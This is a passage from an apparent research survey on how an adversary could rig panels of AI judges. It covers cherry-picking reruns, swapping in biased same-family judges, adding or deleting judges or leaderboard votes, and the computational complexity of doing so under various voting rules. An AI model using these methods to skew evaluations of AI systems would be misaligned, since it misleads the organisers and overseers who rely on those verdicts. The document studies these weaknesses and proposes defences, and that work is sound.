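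Favouritism accounts for only part of these changes. The Gemma judge picked a different winner on 78.8% of pairs when the answers swapped places. Random guessing would do this on only half of pairs, so Gemma must often have chosen an answer for its position. Awuni and colleagues do not report how many of the 18.5% of outcomes that changed did so in favour of the related system, so an adversary might benefit from only some of them.

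Even so, a small but consistent preference can add up. If a panel of four averages its judges' support, replacing an unrelated judge with one from a system's own family would raise that system's support by about 1.7 points (6.7 divided by 4). In the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a well-known leaderboard, the typical gap between neighbouring systems was 1.09 points, although the two scales are not strictly comparable. Awuni and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements could help someone build a biased panel.

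### Replacing the judge with one from another company

Organisers without human labels often check a result by repeating the comparison with another company's judge. Han and Kim (2026) tested this check in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, using 4,000 battles from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two answers from anonymous systems. The battles covered nine systems in 33 pairings. Five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google graded every battle with the answers shown in both orders.

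Han and Kim fixed the prompt, the sample, the rules for reading verdicts, the hypotheses and the analysis code before requesting any of the verdicts they analysed. They made two changes after seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges. They dropped a planned sixth judge for logistical reasons and changed how a majority vote treats ties and missing verdicts. They did not use the majority vote to test the hypotheses.

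They had predicted that the judges would often disagree with voters on single battles but would still rank the systems in nearly the same order. They expected a median Kendall's tau above 0.8, where 1 means identical rankings and −1 means reversed ones. The median was 0.67, with a range from 0.17 to 0.89. The table expresses these values as the number of system pairs, out of 36, that each judge ordered differently from the voters. It also covers the 23 pairings in which the human votes had a statistically clear winner.

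| Judge | Pairs ordered differently | Clear winners found | Same winner as voters | Identical verdict in three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 23 | 22 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2 | 23 | 22 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 19 | 17 | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 | 17 | 15 | 87% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15 | 14 | 7 | 81% |
| Majority of the five | 4 | 21 | 20 | not reported |

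Swapping Haiku for Flash-Lite changed none of the 23 conclusions, and both judges disagreed with the voters on only one of them. Swapping Haiku for Luna reversed six and left nine without a clear winner. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may have contributed to its poor agreement. The voters are also an imperfect standard, since they may prefer a worse answer.

Requiring two low-cost judges from different companies to agree raised the average share of conclusions that matched the voters from 80% to 90%. All of the gain came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. When Luna was one of the two judges, only eight of the 23 pairings still had a conclusion.

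Han and Kim's results also include an exception to the advice to look for a judge in the same family. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own company's systems more than voters did, but Haiku favoured its company's systems less. In battles with exactly one Anthropic system, Haiku scored that system 10.4 points lower than the voters did, while OpenAI's Luna scored it 24.5 points higher. An adversary promoting an Anthropic system would therefore do better with Luna than with Haiku, but could discover this only by testing both.

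Updating a judge to a newer version also replaces it, though less conspicuously. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, moving from one MiniMax release to the next changed accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points on the three pairwise tests, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Moving from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 4-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7%. Two versions with similar accuracy can still vote differently on individual items, so an organiser who updates a judge needs to compare verdicts as well as accuracy.

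### Running the same judge again

Running the same judge again usually changes fewer verdicts than replacing it. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs at temperature 0. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts between runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%, depending on the benchmark. On the items where Gemini's verdict changed at all, its flip rate was about 40%.

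Most of this variation averaged out over a whole benchmark. Gemini chose the same top group of systems in every run, whatever the size of the group, though systems in the middle of the ranking sometimes swapped places. The two Sonnet judges were less consistent, and their top three or top five differed in about half of the pairs of runs. Ayyagari also tested 15 expected results between pairs of systems, most based on developers' model tiers, model generations and public rankings. Twelve held in every Gemini run, but only eight of these also held with every other judge that evaluated them.

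In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found more variation in two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Each model compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the runs disagreed with the judge's majority verdict, although about 30% of the questions had no disagreement. Yagubyan chose closely matched answers and shuffled their order between runs, so the average includes position bias and is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use.

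This variation helps an adversary if they can see a vote before deciding whether to keep it, because one model can then supply votes for both options. Suppose a judge votes fail on an item 80% of the time and pass 20%. An adversary who runs it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one pass, and can then keep that run and discard the others. In election terms, they have replaced a judge with a copy of itself. An organiser can prevent this by fixing the number of runs in advance and counting every run. In Yagubyan's data, the majority verdict of 11 runs matched the verdict of all 50 with 95% probability on average.

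### The chance of overturning a 5–4 vote

An adversary who must commit to adding copies of a model before seeing their votes can only estimate the chance of changing the verdict. Suppose a panel has voted 5 to 4 for fail and the adversary adds m copies of one model. If X of them vote pass, the item passes when 4 + X > 5 + (m − X), or X > (m + 1)/2. Two copies are enough if they always vote pass.

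Now let p be the probability that a copy votes pass. If the copies vote independently, X follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = C(m, x) pˣ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ˣ

Here C(m, x) is the number of ways to choose x copies from m. But copies of one model tend to vote alike. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested juries of one, three and five copies of the smallest Qwen3 model on LLMBar, which scored 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2%. If the copies had voted independently, each with the single copy's accuracy, the jury of five would have scored about 43%, because majority voting lowers accuracy when each judge is wrong more than half the time.

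The audit used a beta-binomial model to allow for the correlation, written ρ. In this model, the chance of a pass vote is a number q that differs from item to item. It averages p and follows a beta distribution with parameters α = ps and β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1. When ρ is high, q is close to 0 or 1 on most items, so the copies nearly always agree. The formula becomes:

P(X = x) = C(m, x) B(x + α, m − x + β) / B(α, β)

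B is the beta function, which spreadsheets and statistical software can compute. The audit applied the formula to correct and incorrect answers. Across its one-model juries, the typical error in predicted accuracy was 0.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 0.4 on a second dataset, PandaLM. Assuming independence gave typical errors of 7.8 and 9.3 points. The same formula can describe pass and fail votes.

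Suppose the model votes "pass" on 80% of items like this one. The table shows the chance that its copies overturn the 5–4 verdict at two correlations, which are close to those the audit measured for MiniMax and Qwen3 juries.

| Copies added | Independent votes | Correlation 0.70 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 75% | 79% |
| 4 | 82% | 78% | 80% |
| 6 | 90% | 79% | 80% |
| 8 | 94% | 79% | 80% |

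With independent votes, the adversary can get as close to certain success as they like by adding copies. With correlated votes, the chance of success levels off at around 80%, because the model favours "fail" on about a fifth of such items, and extra copies then increase the lead they were meant to overturn. Adding an odd number of copies can also be a mistake. Three independent copies succeed only 51% of the time, compared with 64% for two, because a 2–1 split in the adversary's favour only produces a 6–6 tie.

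Correlation between copies of a model helps an adversary when the model usually votes against the verdict the adversary wants. If the model votes pass on only 40% of the items the adversary wants to pass, two independent copies both vote pass 16% of the time, but two copies with a correlation of 0.70 both vote pass 33% of the time.

Correlation between a model's copies also makes a trial run more informative. Suppose the adversary tries the model that votes pass on 80% of items, running it once on the item before adding any copies. If it votes pass, the chance that two further copies both vote pass rises from 75% to 91% at a correlation of 0.70, and from 79% to 98% at 0.95. If it votes fail, the adversary can try another model. The higher the correlation, the closer a trial run comes to meeting the classical theory's assumption that the adversary knows every vote.

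### What the adversary can know in advance

An adversary who can run a judge's model may still predict the wrong vote, because the organiser may keep the prompt secret and a different wording can change the vote. Yagubyan gave the two OpenAI judges two prompts with the same meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested. The test covered only ten questions, so the exact share is uncertain.

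Election theorists have studied control when the adversary has only partial knowledge of the votes. Reger's *Voter Control in k-Approval and k-Veto under Partial Information* considers nine kinds of partial knowledge. Some voters' rankings might have gaps, for example, or the adversary might know some votes fully and others not at all. The adversary must choose a change that works however the unknown parts turn out.

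Under plurality, adding judges remains easy in all nine cases. The adversary adds only judges who certainly support their option, up to the cap, and checks whether it wins even if every uncertain vote goes to the strongest rival. Deleting judges becomes NP-complete in six of the nine. When the adversary knows every vote, removing a judge lowers at most one rival's total. If they know only that a judge will vote for one of three rivals, they have to count that vote in the worst-case total of each, so removing the judge lowers all three totals. Choosing whom to remove then becomes a covering problem similar to Hitting Set.

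The proof works only if the number of options can grow. With a fixed number, such as the three labels in Kohli's panel, there are only a few kinds of uncertain judge, so the adversary can try, in polynomial time, every combination of how many of each kind to remove. Reger's adversary also wants a guarantee, so someone willing to accept a 90% chance of success doesn't need to solve this problem.

An organiser can also draw the judges at random. An adversary can then no longer be certain of the verdict, but can still improve their odds by adding copies of a favourable judge to the pool. Suppose a panel of three is drawn from nine judges who would vote 5 to 4 for fail. Without interference, the panel votes pass 40% of the time. Adding two copies that always vote pass raises the chance to 58%, and adding ten raises it to 85%.

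Computing such odds is closely related to control. *Possible Winners in Noisy Elections* (2014) shows that predicting a winner when some voters may not turn up means counting the sets of added voters that would make a candidate win. *Probabilistic Inference of Winners in Elections by Independent Random Voters* (2021) assumes that each voter takes part independently with a known probability. Under plurality, the chance of winning is quick to compute because each voter affects only one option's total and the totals are independent. For several other rules the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP. This hardness gives a panel little protection, since an adversary can simulate thousands of draws and estimate the chance closely enough to choose between plans.

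Sometimes votes arrive one at a time, and the adversary must decide whether to keep each one before seeing the next. *The Complexity of Online Voter Control in Sequential Elections* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2012) studies when the adversary can guarantee success whatever the later votes are. Suppose six of nine judges have voted, four for pass and two for fail, and the adversary can still delete two votes. The adversary can already guarantee a pass, because even if the other three judges all vote fail, deleting two of their votes leaves pass ahead by 4 to 3.

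By this kind of reasoning, the problem of adding or deleting voters remains easy to compute under plurality. For some other rules, the problem is PSPACE-complete even with two options, so it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Computer scientists generally believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

An adversary who must choose the judges before seeing any of the items has to rely on which system each judge tends to favor on similar items, which a small trial may reveal. In Han and Kim's data, samples of 25 verdicts from Haiku identified the system that voters preferred at least 95% of the time in 22 of the 23 pairings, and so did samples of 25 from Flash-Lite. Keeping the items secret therefore protects individual verdicts better than it protects the overall result.

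### Removing or adding votes on a leaderboard

A few votes can decide a leaderboard comparison even when there are tens of thousands. Chatbot Arena ranks systems with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system i a score θᵢ and sets the probability that i beats j at 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)). The scores are chosen to best fit all the votes, so a vote between two systems can affect the ranking of a third.

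In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. This is control by deleting voters, with each battle as a voter. Trying every set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores exactly. The recalculation confirms every change they report, but the method can miss smaller sets that would also work.

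On one Chatbot Arena dataset, removing two of 57,477 human votes moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first. In those two votes, it had lost to much weaker systems, ranked 43rd and 45th. On a version of Chatbot Arena with AI judges, removing nine of 49,938 votes was enough to change first place. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions, was more robust. Changing its top-ranked system required removing 92 of 3,355 votes by human experts, or 40 of 2,400 votes by AI judges. Neither human nor AI judges produced consistently more fragile rankings. Chatbot Arena needed so few removals partly because its leading systems were nearly tied.

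Adding votes took more effort in simulations. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that 696 dishonest votes would lift the second-placed system to first, and that 557 would push the leader to second. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that adding hundreds of votes to about 1.7 million existing ones could improve a system's rank. In both cases the attacker chooses how to vote in each battle, so the added votes resemble those of made-to-order judges. Chatbot Arena's developers knew of no real attempts to manipulate the ranking when the first study appeared.

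The voters in both rigging studies were people, or bots posing as people, and Chatbot Arena's defences, such as bot detection, limits on how often a user can vote, and logins, are designed for such voters. Bot detection is useless on a panel where every judge is a machine. Each judge on a panel also has far more influence than a single visitor to a website, because it votes in every comparison. In Han and Kim's study, each judge gave a verdict on nearly all of the 4,000 battles, so replacing one judge replaced thousands of votes.

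## A panel that approves or rejects each of many answers

When a model has written many answers to one question, an organiser can ask every judge to approve or reject each answer, then choose the one with the most approvals. Election theorists call this approval voting. Approval voting complicates the adversary's task because a judge who approves the answer the adversary wants may also approve its strongest rivals. The adversary therefore has to look at which combination of answers each judge approves, instead of only counting the judges on each side as under plurality.

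### Choosing among 16 answers

Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) tested a panel of this kind in *Multi-Agent Verification*. A language model wrote 16 answers to each question, the judges approved or rejected every answer, and the answer with the most approvals became the output. Each judge was either Gemini-1.5-Flash or GPT-4o-mini, with a prompt that told it what to check (such as the mathematics or the logic) and how to check it (such as going step by step). When Gemini-1.5-Flash wrote the answers, the panel's choice was correct on 66.0% of questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, compared with 59.0% for the most common final answer. *FUSE* (2026) studies a similar arrangement in which judges give scores instead of approvals.

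Lifshitz and colleagues wrote 20 judges and, for each subject, kept the subset that did best on a set of validation questions. The selected panels did at least as well as a panel of all 20 in all eight comparisons, and better by up to four percentage points. They also replaced each selected panel with the same number of runs of its best judge. The varied panel did better than the copies in seven of the eight comparisons, though often by a small margin. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, its lead was between 0.4 and 2.3 points. In the remaining comparison, on graduate-level science, the copies did six points better. An organiser who monitors only accuracy might therefore not notice that someone has filled the panel with copies of one judge.

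Some systems vote on each answer separately and accept every one that gets enough approvals. An adversary can then use simple arithmetic to work out the effect of adding or removing judges. In *A²Search* (2025), four models from Anthropic and OpenAI checked whether retrieved evidence supported each candidate answer. At least three models supported 19,529 answers, and at least two supported 36,096. If the rule requires three votes, adding a fifth judge who supports everything would therefore nearly double the number of accepted answers. The quality would fall, because two of the paper's authors agreed with 96% of a sample of answers with at least three votes, but with only 79% of a sample with at least two.

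### Blocking an answer and making one win

When only the most-approved answer wins, it is much easier to compute which judges to add or remove to block an answer than to make one win. In *Anyone but Him*, Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved that, under approval voting, blocking a candidate by adding or deleting voters (destructive control) can be solved in polynomial time, while making a candidate win by either method (constructive control) is NP-hard.

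Suppose answer a has 9 approvals, b has 7 and d has 6. To stop a from winning alone, the adversary needs only one rival to tie with it. Adding two judges who approve b and reject a produces a tie, because each closes the gap by one. If the pool doesn't contain two such judges, the adversary can look for three who approve d and reject a. The adversary can also produce a tie by deleting two judges who approved a but not b. The panel must contain at least two of these, because a has two more approvals than b.

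Copying makes blocking even easier. A single judge who approves b and rejects a can supply both of the votes needed, so the adversary only has to find the closest rival that some available judge approves while rejecting a.

To make b the sole winner, the adversary has to put it ahead of both a and d. Adding a judge who approves b and d but not a helps b against a but leaves the gap between b and d unchanged. The problem is hard because, with many rivals, the adversary has to find a small group of judges who together reject each rival often enough for b to overtake it.

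### Exact cover by 3-sets

The hardness proof uses an NP-complete problem called exact cover by 3-sets. An instance consists of 3k elements and a list of sets that each contain three of them. The question is whether some k of these sets together contain every element exactly once.

Hemaspaandra and colleagues turn any such instance with k of at least 2 into a control problem:

- The options are w, which the adversary wants to win, and one rival for each of the 3k elements.
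- The panel has k − 2 judges, who all approve every rival and reject w.
- The pool has one judge for each set, who approves w and the three rivals in that set.
- The cap is k.

If an exact cover exists, the adversary adds the k judges corresponding to the cover's sets. Then w has k approvals and each rival has (k − 2) + 1 = k − 1, so w wins alone.

It remains to show that w cannot win in any other way. If the adversary adds only k − 1 judges, w has k − 1 approvals, but so does at least one rival, because every added judge approves three of them. With fewer additions, w doesn't overtake the rivals' starting total. The adversary must therefore add exactly k judges, and each rival can gain at most one approval, since a second would tie it with w. The k added judges give 3k approvals to the 3k rivals, so each rival gains exactly one and the judges' sets form an exact cover. The control problem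 is therefore NP-hard.

With k = 3, there are nine rivals, numbered 1 to 9, and the panel is a single judge who approves all nine. Suppose the pool has six judges, who approve w along with these rivals:

| Pool judge | Rivals approved |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 4, 5, 6 |
| C | 6, 7, 8 |
| D | 1, 4, 7 |
| E | 2, 5, 8 |
| F | 3, 6, 9 |

Adding D, E and F gives w three approvals and every rival two. No other choice works. An adversary who starts with A and B, who approve no rival in common, would need a third judge who approves 7, 8 and 9, and the pool has none. Adding C as the third judge gives rival 6 a third approval, which ties it with w.

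The proof for deleting judges is similar. The panel contains one judge for each set, who approves only that set's three rivals, and enough other judges to give every option, including w, the same total. For w to win alone, every rival must lose an approval. Removing a judge who approves w never helps, and removing any other judge takes an approval from only three rivals. So k deletions are enough only if the removed judges correspond to an exact cover.

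### Copying judges with a cap and without one

Allowing copies of judges does not make the adding problem easier in general if the cap remains. In the construction above, adding the same pool judge twice would give three rivals two extra approvals each. Each would then have (k − 2) + 2 = k approvals, as many as w, so a successful plan never includes a copy. The same construction therefore proves that the problem with copying is NP-hard. It is also still NP-complete, because a proposed list of judge types and numbers can be checked quickly.

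Removing the cap makes the problem easy. Hemaspaandra and colleagues always limit the number of added voters, so the test for the uncapped case is worked out here. Adding a judge who approves w increases w's lead over a rival by one if the judge rejects that rival, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. So with unlimited copying, w can become the sole winner exactly when, for each rival that w does not already beat, some pool judge approves w and rejects that rival.

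If such judges exist, the adversary goes through the rivals one at a time, adding enough copies of a suitable judge to put w ahead of each. Later additions don't undo these leads. If no such judge exists for a rival that w doesn't already beat, w can't gain on that rival, however many copies the adversary adds.

Suppose w has 6 approvals, a has 8, b has 7 and c has 5. One available judge approves w, b and c, and another approves w and a. The adversary needs three copies of the first judge for w to overtake a, and two copies of the second for w to overtake b. After these five additions, w has 11 approvals, a and b have 10 each, and c has 8. If every available judge who approved w also approved a, the adversary could not make w the sole winner.

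The problem is hard because of the cap on how many judges the adversary can add or remove, whether or not they can copy judges. With a fixed pool and no cap, the adversary can add every judge who approves w and check the result. With no cap on deletions, they can remove every judge who rejects w, and w then wins alone if each rival is rejected by at least one remaining judge. With a cap, they need judges who each help against many rivals at once.

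This economy problem can be written as an integer program, a set of linear conditions on whole numbers. Let s(r) be the number of approvals for r, and let xᵢ be the number of copies added of type i, counting only types that approve w. The adversary wants the smallest total of the xᵢ such that, for every rival r:

Σ xᵢ over types i that reject r ≥ s(r) − s(w) + 1

The right-hand side is how much w must still gain on r, and it is zero or negative if w already leads. With a fixed pool, each xᵢ is also at most the number of judges of that type.

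### Settling for a few extra judges

An adversary who can add slightly more judges than the minimum may not need to solve the hard problem. They can repeatedly add whichever judge approves w and rejects the most rivals that w has yet to overtake. In the nine-rival example, an unlucky adversary using this method might add A, then B, then C, leaving only rival 6 level with w. Adding A again gives w four approvals and leaves no rival with more than three. The method therefore uses four judges, one more than the minimum.

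When copying is allowed, this method never adds vastly more judges than necessary. Let D be the total gain that w still needs, summed over all the rivals it has yet to overtake. If k copies would be enough, at least one of the judges in that plan reduces D by at least D/k, because together they reduce it to zero. The judge the adversary adds reduces D by at least as much. After t additions, the remaining total is at most D(1 − 1/k)ᵗ, which falls below 1, and so to zero, once t exceeds k ln D. In the example, D is 18 and k is 3, so the method is guaranteed to need at most nine judges, although four were enough. NP-hardness therefore protects a panel mainly against an adversary whose cap is close to the true minimum.

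If the adversary can add made-to-order judges, the problem is no longer hard to compute. Each judge prompted to approve only w gives w one more approval and its rivals none, so the adversary needs s(r) − s(w) + 1 of them, where r is the most-approved rival. The formula is the same for plurality. Such a prompt may be hard to write without seeing the answers, but an adversary who knows them could name a detail that only w contains.

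Copies of a real judge may not all approve the same answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) models repeated calls to one verifier by giving each answer its own probability of approval. Suppose a judge approves w 90% of the time and a rival 60% of the time. Each copy then adds 0.3 on average to w's lead over that rival, so enough copies will almost certainly put w ahead. The same copies may reduce w's lead over another rival, which cannot happen when the copies all vote identically and approve w. The adversary therefore needs a mix of judges that increases w's lead over every rival on average. If the adversary has estimated the probabilities from trial runs, linear programming can find such a mix when one exists. This takes polynomial time because the proportions need not be whole numbers.

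### Fixing the number of approvals

An organiser might ask each judge to approve a fixed number of answers, such as the three it ranks highest. This is a scoring rule, in which every judge ranks the answers and each place in the ranking earns a set number of points. The Borda count, another scoring rule, gives no points for last place and one more point for each place above it.

Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2014), in *A Control Dichotomy for Pure Scoring Rules*, determined exactly which pure scoring rules make constructive control by adding voters easy. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor (2016), in *Complexity Dichotomies for Unweighted Scoring Rules*, did the same for deleting voters. A scoring rule is "pure" if adding an option inserts one number into the list of points and leaves the others unchanged. Both papers count a tie for first place as a win. The table lists results for some of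 these rules and for unrestricted approval, where w must win alone. "Easy" means solvable in polynomial time and "hard" means NP-complete.

| What each judge does | Adding judges | Deleting judges |
|---|---|---|
| Approves exactly one or two answers | easy | easy |
| Approves exactly three | easy | hard |
| Approves exactly four, or any larger fixed number | hard | hard |
| Rejects exactly one or two answers | easy | easy |
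| Rejects exactly three | hard | easy |
| Rejects exactly four, or any larger fixed number | hard | hard |
| Gives 2 points to the best, 0 to the worst, 1 to the rest | easy | easy |
| Ranks all answers by the Borda count | hard | hard |
| Approves any number of answers | hard | hard |

The change between three and four approvals comes from the number of rivals each useful pool judge approves alongside w. With three approvals, that number is two, so each such judge can be drawn as a line joining two points that represent rivals. Adding k of these judges fixes w's final total, and therefore how many more approvals each rival can receive. The adversary then has to choose k lines without exceeding any point's limit. This is a matching problem, which known methods solve in polynomial time. With four approvals, each useful judge approves w and three rivals, so the lines become triples, as in exact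 cover by 3-sets.

When each judge rejects a fixed number of answers, the adversary wants every strong rival to get enough rejections. If each added judge rejects two rivals, the task is to cover points with lines that each join two of them, which is again easy. If each rejects three, the task is to cover the points with groups of three.

Deleting a judge's vote has the same effect on the gaps between options as adding a vote with all the points negated. Deleting a judge who approves three answers is therefore equivalent to adding one who rejects those three, which is why the results for three approvals and three rejections are reversed in the table. The deletion results took more work to prove because an adversary who deletes judges can remove any member of the panel, while one who adds judges cannot touch the existing panel. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor had to construct panels in which the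 votes meant to stay were unattractive to delete. They found the same easy and hard cases for bribery, in which an adversary replaces up to k judges with ones who vote as the adversary chooses.

A small change in the points can also change how hard the problem is. Under the rule that gives the best answer 2 points, the worst 0 and the rest 1, each vote in effect moves one point from its last choice to its first. Choosing judges to add is then like sending points through a network in a minimum-cost flow problem, and standard flow methods solve it. If the best answer gets 3 points instead of 2, the problem becomes NP-complete.

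Fixing the number of approvals per judge can also let an adversary help w by adding answers. If judges can approve as many answers as they like and assess each one separately, a new answer leaves the other totals unchanged. Hemaspaandra and colleagues proved in *Anyone but Him* that approval voting is therefore immune to constructive control by adding candidates. But a judge limited to three approvals may have to drop an answer when a better one appears, so an adversary could add answers that take approvals away from w's rivals.

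### Counting judges by type

The results in the table assume that the input lists every ballot separately. In *High-Multiplicity Election Problems*, Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2019) studied elections that list each type of vote once, with a count. They expected more problems to become hard, because a method that handles voters one by one can take exponentially many steps in the length of this shorter input. Giving each voter a weight, which also lets a short input represent many votes, usually does make election problems harder.

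They found that control by adding voters stays easy for exactly the same scoring rules. Most of the existing methods needed only modest changes:

- Greedy methods, which add the most useful voter at each step, can add a whole block of identical voters after one division.
- Matching methods can give each line a capacity, the number of available voters of that type, instead of drawing it many times.
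- Flow methods can use the same network with larger capacities, because their running time depends on the number of digits in the capacities.

Greedy methods sometimes need to know the favoured option's final score in advance, and trying every possible score takes too long when the numbers are large. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra instead treated the unknown score as a variable in a small integer program. Integer programming is NP-complete in general, but Hendrik Lenstra proved in 1983 that it takes polynomial time when the number of variables is fixed, even when the numbers are large.

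These findings also apply to copying judges under a cap. An adversary who can add at most k judges can't use more than k of any type, so an unlimited supply of a type is equivalent to a supply of k. Listing each type with a supply of k turns the copying problem into one that Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra solved. So for every scoring rule under which adding judges from a fixed pool is easy, adding copies under a cap is easy too, even when the cap is a million.

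Even when judges can be copied, the problem stays hard for the Borda count and for panels whose judges reject exactly three answers, though copying could in principle have made it easier. In their 2014 construction for these rules, Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Schnoor use 3k rivals and allow at most k judges to be added. Each judge in the pool puts three of the rivals in the last three places, and the favoured option wins only if every rival is in one of these places on at least one added ballot. Each added judge covers only three rivals, so adding two copies of the same judge would leave some rival uncovered.

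The shorter description can still make an easy problem hard. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra showed this with an artificial rule under which an option wins if it receives exactly half of all approvals. In their problem, the adversary adds options rather than voters. Suppose option w has 11 approvals, the options that could be added have 3, 5, 6 and 8, and each voter approves only one option. For w to win, the added options' approvals must sum to exactly 11, as 3 and 8 do. If the input lists every ballot, a method that keeps a table of all reachable totals runs in polynomial time. If the input gives the counts in digits, the table can be exponentially larger than the input, and the problem is NP-complete. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra found no natural election problem that went from polynomial-time to NP-hard in this way.

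### Few answers, few judges or a small cap

The problems in this section are also hard only when the number of answers can grow. If the number of answers is fixed, so is the number of possible ballots, and an integer program needs only one variable for each. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra use this to show that adding or deleting voters is easy under every scoring rule when the number of options is fixed. The same argument works for approval voting. With four answers, a judge who approves w can cast only eight different ballots, depending on which of the three rivals the judge also approves.

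With 16 answers, there are 32,768 such ways, so the argument is less useful for a panel like that of Lifshitz and colleagues. But their pool had only 20 judges, so there are at most 20 variables, however many copies the adversary can add. A plain search may be enough, because a computer can quickly count the votes for all 184,756 ways to add ten different judges, or for the roughly 20 million ways if copies are allowed. Deleting is easier, because 20 judges form only about a million subsets. *Schulze and Ranked-Pairs Voting are Fixed-Parameter Tractable to Bribe, Manipulate, and Control* (2012) uses the same brute-force argument to show that voter control is manageable under two more complicated rules when there are few voters.

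A small cap on how many judges can be added or removed helps the adversary less if the pool is very large. For a fixed cap k, trying every selection takes time polynomial in the pool size, but the exponent grows with k. A pool of 1,000 judges offers about 166 million selections of three and more than eight trillion selections of five. *Parameterized Control Complexity in Fallback Voting* (2010) proved that under fallback voting, which combines approvals with rankings, constructive control by adding or deleting voters is W[2]-hard when the cap is the parameter. This is strong evidence that no method can keep the running time to a fixed power of the pool size times a factor that depends only on k. Such methods exist for destructive control.

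Lifshitz and colleagues built their 20 judges from only two models and suggest that language models could write many more checking strategies. A larger pool of judges might make the panel more accurate, but an exact search for the smallest change would take more computation. The greedy method would still be fast, and any new judge might approve w and reject a rival that every earlier supporter of w had approved.

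## A panel that ranks answers and compares them head to head

Approvals do not show which of several approved answers a judge thinks best. To find out, an organiser can ask each judge to rank all the answers, and then compare the answers two at a time. Answer w beats answer a if more than half the judges rank w above a. Under the rule in this section, an answer that beats every other wins. It is called the Condorcet winner, after the French mathematician behind the jury theorem.

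Sometimes no answer beats every other answer head to head. If three judges rank the answers abc, bca and cab from best to worst, the panel prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, each time by 2 to 1. The head-to-head rule alone then gives no winner, so a working panel needs a fallback.

### Panels that use rankings

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, ran a panel of three GPT-4o versions and three Claude models. Each model answered a question, then ranked all six anonymised answers, including its own. The researchers combined the rankings in several ways and compared the results with Chatbot Arena's human ranking of the same models. Copeland's method scores each answer by its head-to-head wins. The Kemeny–Young method picks the ranking that disagrees least with the judges, counted pair by pair. Both methods put a Condorcet winner first if one exists.

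On a set of general questions written by GPT-4, the average correlation with the human ranking was 0.37 for Kemeny–Young, 0.34 for Copeland, 0.30 for the Borda count and −0.15 for instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the weakest option. The best single judge reached 0.31. The correlations vary a great deal from question to question, but the choice of rule clearly affects how well the panel agrees with the human ranking.

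Head-to-head comparison is also used to choose an output. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) uses AI judging to compare candidate translations in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders to reduce position bias. A candidate's score is the sum of its results, counting 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The paper traces the idea to Ramon Llull, who proposed a round-robin election in the thirteenth century.

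### Blocking an answer

A Condorcet winner must beat every other answer head to head, so an adversary can easily stop one by spoiling a single comparison. Suppose nine judges prefer c to a by 8 to 1, to b by 6 to 3, and to d by 5 to 4. Adding one judge who ranks d above c ties c and d at 5 to 5, and deleting one who ranks c above d ties them at 4 to 4. Either way, c no longer beats every other answer, even though it still beats a by a wide margin.

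The general method of Hemaspaandra and colleagues works much as it does under plurality. To block c by adding judges, the adversary picks the closest rival that enough judges in the pool prefer to c. If judges can be copied, one such judge is enough. To block c by deleting judges, the adversary picks the closest rival overall. If c leads that rival by k judges, the adversary removes k of the judges who prefer c to that rival.

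The outcome then depends on the fallback. Under Copeland's method, c would still have two wins and a tie in this example and might finish first.

### Making an answer win

An adversary never hurts w by adding a judge who supports it under plurality or approval voting, but when the panel compares answers head to head, the same judge can help w against one rival and hurt it against another.

Suppose w loses to a by 3 to 6 and beats b by 8 to 1, and the judges available to add all rank b first, w second and a third. Each added judge gives w a vote against a and b a vote against w. With four added, w beats a by 7 to 6 and b by 8 to 5. With six, w still wins, by 9 to 6 and 8 to 7. A seventh ties b with w at 8 to 8, so w no longer wins. The adversary must therefore add four, five or six judges to make w win.

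These limits are hard to satisfy together when there are many rivals and many kinds of judge. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that deciding whether an option can be made the Condorcet winner is NP-complete, whether by adding voters or by deleting them. They explained that one voter can change several comparisons at once, and that voters' effects partly cancel and partly reinforce each other.

Their proof for adding judges uses exact cover by 3-sets, the problem from the approval proof. There are 3k rivals, and the panel has k − 3 judges who all rank w last. The pool has one judge for each set, who ranks that set's three rivals above w and the others below. At most k judges can be added. If k are added and two of them rank the same rival above w, w fails to beat that rival. So if w wins, the k sets don't overlap and must form an exact cover. Adding fewer than k judges also fails to make w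 win.

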